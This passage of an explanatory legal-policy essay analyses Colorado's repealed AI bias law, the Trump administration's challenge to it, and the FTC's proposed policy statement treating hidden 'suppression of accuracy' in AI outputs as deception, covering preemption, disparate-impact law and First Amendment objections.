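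The administration could fairly cite the 2024 results as a sign that developers sometimes replace one bias with its opposite. Colorado's Act did not cause this, because it never took effect. It would also have applied to bias against white applicants or men, since its definition protects people of any race or sex. The 2026 result suggests that a model can lose one bias without gaining the opposite one. These gaps are small, though, and the audit tests only whether models treat similar applicants differently, not whether a penalty for career breaks predicts job performance.

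### The missing word "unlawful"

The perfect screen would be a serious problem for Colorado if the 2024 Act had required equal pass rates, but the Act covers only the gaps that discrimination law forbids. Trump's order reads as though the Act did require equal pass rates, because its quotation from the Act, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), leaves out "unlawful". Without that word, any gap between protected groups could be a violation. The Justice Department's press release also leaves it out, describing the Act as requiring companies to prevent "unintentional disparate impact".

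Federal employment law permits some practices that exclude more people from one group than another. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for certain jobs. The requirements excluded many Black workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. Congress set out the current rules in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

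The faulty screen fails this test because the penalty does not predict performance and the tool works better without the penalty. The retailer should win if it used the perfect screen, because that screen passes exactly the people who can do the job and no alternative would do that with a smaller gap. The disparity would then be lawful, so it would not count as algorithmic discrimination, and the Act would not have required the company to change any scores.

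This reading is not certain. The legislators did not define "unlawful", and they repealed the Act before any court interpreted it. The rules on disparate impact also differ between hiring, lending, housing and insurance. Still, the word seems to have no purpose unless it incorporated the limits of existing discrimination law.

The Justice Department replies that companies will balance their results by group long before they reach a court. The retailer sees only that 50 people from one group passed and 25 from the other. To use the defense, it needs evidence that its tool predicts performance. That evidence is expensive to gather and always incomplete, because the retailer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Equalizing the numbers may look cheaper, and the Act's annual impact assessments added to the pressure to do so.

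This is the administration's best argument, and the drop from 200 correct judgments to 175 illustrates the harm it has in mind. But it is a prediction about how companies would behave, and nobody can check it now that the Act has been repealed. Employers have faced disparate-impact liability for more than fifty years, so the incentive is not new. The federal ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex makes the crudest kind of balancing risky. Under the Act, using a system solely for self-testing to find or prevent discrimination did not count as algorithmic discrimination, so a company could investigate the cause of a gap without the test itself being a violation.

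Federal pressure could itself make AI outputs less accurate. Consumer Finance Monitor advises lenders and their AI vendors to consider whether the Commission might treat their bias testing and output adjustments as "suppressing accuracy". If companies respond by testing less, they will be less likely to discover faulty screens.

### What Colorado's governor and attorney general wanted

In his May 2024 signing statement, Governor Jared Polis complained that the Act regulated results regardless of intent, an objection close to the Justice Department's argument. He asked legislators to reexamine that idea before the law took effect, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. His claim that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct was incomplete, since employers had been liable for some unintentional discrimination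 since 1971. He also worried about a separate discrimination framework for AI alone and about the effect on Colorado's technology industry.

Attorney General Phil Weiser also wanted the law changed, though he favored fixing it over repealing it, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*. KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) quotes a letter he sent to congressional leaders before Trump signed the December order, in which he wrote that the law had "much room for improvement". But he called the administration's threat to withhold federal money unlawful and unconstitutional, and said Colorado would go to court.

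Polis was less confrontational. He had initially supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Axios, and still wanted a national framework. The day after Trump signed the order, Polis told Colorado Politics that he was "very frustrated" with Congress for failing to act (*Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*). He put his hopes in a new state bill that would also protect Colorado's broadband funding.

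Neither man objected to the Act on the grounds that it would make AI outputs false. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that Polis had been urging legislators to revise the Act for two years by the time its replacement reached him. The repeal is therefore poor evidence that Colorado came to accept Trump's claim. The federal lawsuit may still have influenced the details of the replacement, which dropped the diversity exemption less than three weeks after the Justice Department challenged it.

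## Can a state discrimination law be overridden as a mandate to deceive?

States often require companies to sell a product that is slower, more expensive or less effective than it could be, and federal law usually allows this. So even proof that Colorado's law made hiring tools less accurate would not be enough to defeat it. The administration also needs a federal law that forbids what Colorado requires. Trump chose Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, and on July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement explaining how the argument would work.

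The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the policy statement and took comments until July 31, according to the FTC (2026). The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the FTC has adopted a final version or whether anyone has used the theory in court. xAI and the Justice Department did not use Section 5 as a ground for challenging Colorado in April.

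Even a final policy statement would create no new legal duty. In a policy statement, an agency explains to the public how it reads the law and plans to enforce it. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes such a statement as normally "the least binding form of guidance" an agency can give.

### From advertising to preemption

The Commission's argument starts from the claim that AI companies have explicitly and implicitly advertised their systems as aiming for the best output possible within technical limits. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of its evidence, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". On this argument, customers who have absorbed the marketing reasonably expect accuracy unless told otherwise.

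The Commission then applies the test for deception it has used since the 1980s. Under that test, a company breaks the law if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choices. The Commission thinks a company probably does this when it secretly and deliberately steers a model's outputs toward aims users did not ask for or expect. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when answering a factual question.

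The developer's motive makes no difference. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the Commission treats pressure from a state law as one possible reason for steering, alongside public criticism and the company's own policy preferences. A company that quietly altered its outputs to satisfy Colorado would therefore have no defense. The Commission's brief preemption argument is that federal law impliedly displaces a state law to the extent that the two conflict, and that a law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" obviously conflicts with Section 5.

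Suppose the Denver software company advertises that its résumé tool finds the strongest applicants, then adds five points to every woman's score without telling the retailer. The retailer would not be getting the product advertised, and the Commission could probably bring a case under ordinary deception law, whether or not Colorado's law had prompted the change. But that case would be against the company, and it would not by itself establish that the state law is invalid.

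Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out two important limits to the theory. First, it doesn't cover ordinary errors. A developer does not violate Section 5 just because its model's technical limitations lead it to invent a court case, but the developer might if it understates how often this happens. Second, disclosure can cure the deception. A company may pursue aims other than accuracy if it tells users clearly enough, though a line buried in the terms of service probably won't suffice.

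By July, Colorado had already repealed the law Trump named. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that the state had "materially revised" it, but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter, the Commission worries that AI companies could still be liable when their customers' use of a product has discriminatory results. They could be, but only within the 2026 Act's limits on developers' liability, and the duty not to discriminate comes from the state's general law.

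Federal law creates similar pressure. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, cites a 2024 ruling by a federal court in California that let a man pursue disparate-impact claims against Workday, a software company. He had been rejected for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools. He sued under federal discrimination statutes, which Section 5 cannot preempt because they are also federal law. If exposing a developer to liability for its customers' hiring decisions amounts to ordering it to deceive those customers, then the federal statutes order it to deceive them too.

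### What disclosure does to the conflict

Courts find an implied conflict when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws at once, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

The Commission's own remedy, disclosure, makes the first kind of conflict hard to find. Steptoe points out that a company could comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5 by prominently disclosing that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of what users would otherwise expect. The Denver software company could stop counting employment gaps and print a notice saying so above every list of scores. It would then comply with Colorado's law without deceiving the retailer. Neither of Colorado's Acts forbids such a notice, and both require developers to give their customers information about the product.

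The Commission could reply that its disclosure standard is demanding. The further a product departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be, and Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough. The required warnings might hurt sales so much that some companies would rather not give them. That would make compliance expensive, but the Supreme Court has required much more than expense to establish impossibility.

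The Commission's better argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to federal law. Arnold & Porter suggests the argument might be that the state pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully, which makes hidden distortion more likely. The Commission wouldn't have to show that obeying both laws is impossible, but it would have to identify a federal purpose that Colorado's law frustrates. The purpose of Section 5 is to stop companies from misleading people about their products, and it has never required those products to be as accurate as possible.

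Almost any regulation that changes a product gives its maker a chance to lie about the change. If a state limited the salt in canned soup, a manufacturer might keep advertising the old recipe. The obvious remedy would be to sue the manufacturer over its advertising and leave the salt limit alone.

A court would not have to accept the Commission's view of the conflict either. In 2009 the Supreme Court allowed a patient's state-law claim against the drug maker Wyeth over an inadequate warning label, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label and had said that such claims obstructed its work. The Court said that the weight of an agency's view of such a conflict depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

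The Commission has a consistency problem. In April 2021, Commission staff lawyer Elisa Jillson told businesses in *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI* that Section 5 would cover the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. She gave the example of a developer that promises "100% unbiased hiring decisions" after training its tool on data that lacked racial or gender diversity.

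Under both the old guidance and the new proposal, the Commission would punish a company for selling something different from what it advertised. But in 2021 the Denver software company could protect itself from the Commission by finding and removing bias in its tool, while under the 2026 proposal it might have to warn customers that it had done so. Jillson's post was staff advice, so a court might give the change little weight. The Commission's case against Rite Aid over its facial-recognition system is harder to dismiss as one employee's opinion.

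### What Congress has left to the states

The Commission concedes that the FTC Act contains no clause preempting state law. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), joined by twenty other attorneys general including Colorado's Phil Weiser, contrasts the Act with the federal law on cigarette advertising, in which Congress expressly barred some state requirements. Public Citizen's *Brief comment period for FTC's AI policy statement ends soon* adds that every state has a consumer law modeled on Section 5. Congress has let state and federal rules on deception coexist for decades, which makes it less likely that it meant Section 5 to override state laws on related subjects.

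The Commission relies on implied preemption, which needs no such clause. On this point it cites only a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, explain why that case is a poor match. Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, including ways to examine how pipeline companies raised money, and Michigan was regulating within that system. Section 5 is a general ban on misleading or unfair business conduct, and no comparable federal system governs AI design.

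The groups also compare the proposal with a failed attempt by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce a policy statement. The FCC adopted the statement, on internet freedom, in 2005 and tried to enforce its principles against Comcast three years later for interfering with file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not connected it to a responsibility that Congress had assigned. The comparison works better against preemption than against the rest of the proposal, because the FTC clearly has the power to sue companies that deceive consumers and doesn't need a policy statement to use it.

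The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally skeptical of regulation, suggests that the Commission may be making only a narrower claim, that obeying a state law is no defense to a charge of deception. If so, the Commission is probably right. The Denver company can't excuse a false advertisement by explaining that Colorado gave it a reason to change the product. But the state law would remain in force, and the proposal would not do what Trump asked for in December.

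Congress could settle the question by preempting state AI laws directly. It had not done so when the attorneys general filed their comment on July 31, and whether it has since is unconfirmed.

### What users expect

Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, likens the proposal to the Commission's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. He objects that the new proposal does not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer".

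The law does not require this much. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group that also opposes the proposal, acknowledges that the Commission need not prove that a particular person was deceived. The Commission must show that a material claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people. In a case against one company, it could use that company's advertisements to show this.

The objection is stronger against a claim about what everyone expects from the whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the Commission offers no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. They add that companies compete by making different promises, such as a "truth-seeking" Grok and a "safe, accurate, and secure" Claude. The Commission does cite a finding that more than 90% of users accept AI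 outputs without further fact-checking. This shows that people rely on the answers, so a hidden change could do real harm, but it doesn't show what they think a developer has designed the system to do.

It is also not obvious that a developer surprises anyone by following discrimination law. The ACLU and the attorneys general argue that customers expect the products they buy to be lawful. The Denver retailer has particular reason to expect this, since it could itself be sued over whom it rejects. The ACLU also cites a survey in which 91% of British adults thought AI systems should treat people fairly. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can want fairness without expecting it, and Americans might answer differently.

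The Commission's best reply is that a customer who expects a lawful tool may not expect an overcautious one. Suppose the software company drops a useful and legal skills test from its scoring because it fears an expensive lawsuit. The retailer might well feel misled if nobody told it. But the company would have gone further than Colorado required, so it would be hard to say that the state ordered the deception. The Commission would again have to argue that the law's indirect pressure is an obstacle.

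### The government as judge of accuracy

The objection that critics of the proposal share most widely is based on the First Amendment. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no unaltered, neutral version of a language model for a developer to return to. After its initial training, a model needs further training to hold a useful conversation, and developers have to choose which answers to reward. The groups regard those choices as protected expression and say that the Commission would be making itself the judge of which ones are accurate enough. They compare this to an agency telling newspapers that, because they advertise truthful reporting, they must drop any hidden ideological aim or print a prominent disclaimer.

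Arnold & Porter expects the Commission to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reads the proposal in roughly this way. It describes the proposal's legal analysis, which concerns what companies claim about their models, as "anodyne" despite the surrounding rhetoric about ideology. If xAI promised that Grok never favored a political party and secretly trained it to favor one, the Commission could challenge the promise without deciding which party was right.

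That answer works well for specific promises but less well for general promises to be accurate or helpful, because the Commission must then decide whether an AI's answer on a disputed subject is accurate before it can call the advertising false. This is more worrying because the Commission warns against developers who put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy, which the three groups see as singling out one side of a political debate. They say they would object equally if a future Commission used the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

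A required disclosure could also raise a free speech problem. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, but a statement that a company has put ideology above accuracy is controversial. A notice that a hiring tool ignores employment gaps is much easier to defend. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF themselves suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might be constitutional, because the prompts already exist and publishing them doesn't force anyone to take a position.

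The administration's support for xAI also makes its position awkward. If a court accepts xAI's free-speech claim against Colorado, the FTC will find it harder to punish a developer for steering. The ACLU avoids this difficulty by separating speech from conduct. In its view, the First Amendment protects a chatbot's essay on affirmative action, but a system's rejection of job applicants is conduct that governments have long regulated. This distinction would leave Colorado's rules on hiring and lending mostly intact while restricting the FTC's control over chatbots.

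Vagueness adds to the concern about speech. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the Commission has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives", and the Commission admits that the line marking bias "may be difficult to draw". The attorneys general note that developers already alter outputs for many reasons, for example to avoid helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Few people would call that deceptive, but it puts another aim ahead of answering the question.

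The Commission can fairly reply that deception law has always used broad terms and worked out their meaning case by case. A secretly falsified answer to a factual question would be a clear violation under any sensible definition. But companies have to make decisions before those cases arise. An investigation is expensive even for a company that eventually wins, so a cautious developer may change a lawful product to avoid one.

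Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fear that officials will use this uncertainty against companies they dislike. They say the Commission never acted against xAI after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions in 2025. That episode looks more like undisclosed steering than anything Colorado has required. But xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, and one case of inaction before the proposal existed is limited evidence of how the Commission would enforce the proposal.

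### Where the critics part company

Some opponents of the proposal don't want to save Colorado's law. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, agree with the Commission that a patchwork of state rules is a serious problem. They write for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and cite a count of more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country, most of them in the states. They argue that a company generally can't build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. They want Congress to create a national framework and reject using Section 5 in the meantime as a "blank check" for policing speech.

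The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly credits the Commission with drawing attention to the free-speech problems in state laws, but urges restraint about the Commission's own authority. The ACLU and the attorneys general defend the states' power to regulate AI in hiring, housing and credit, and so do not want Congress to take it away.

Most support for the proposal is partial. Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, calls the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue. The attorneys general accept both points. They too want to hold AI companies to their advertising, and their states' consumer laws already let them.
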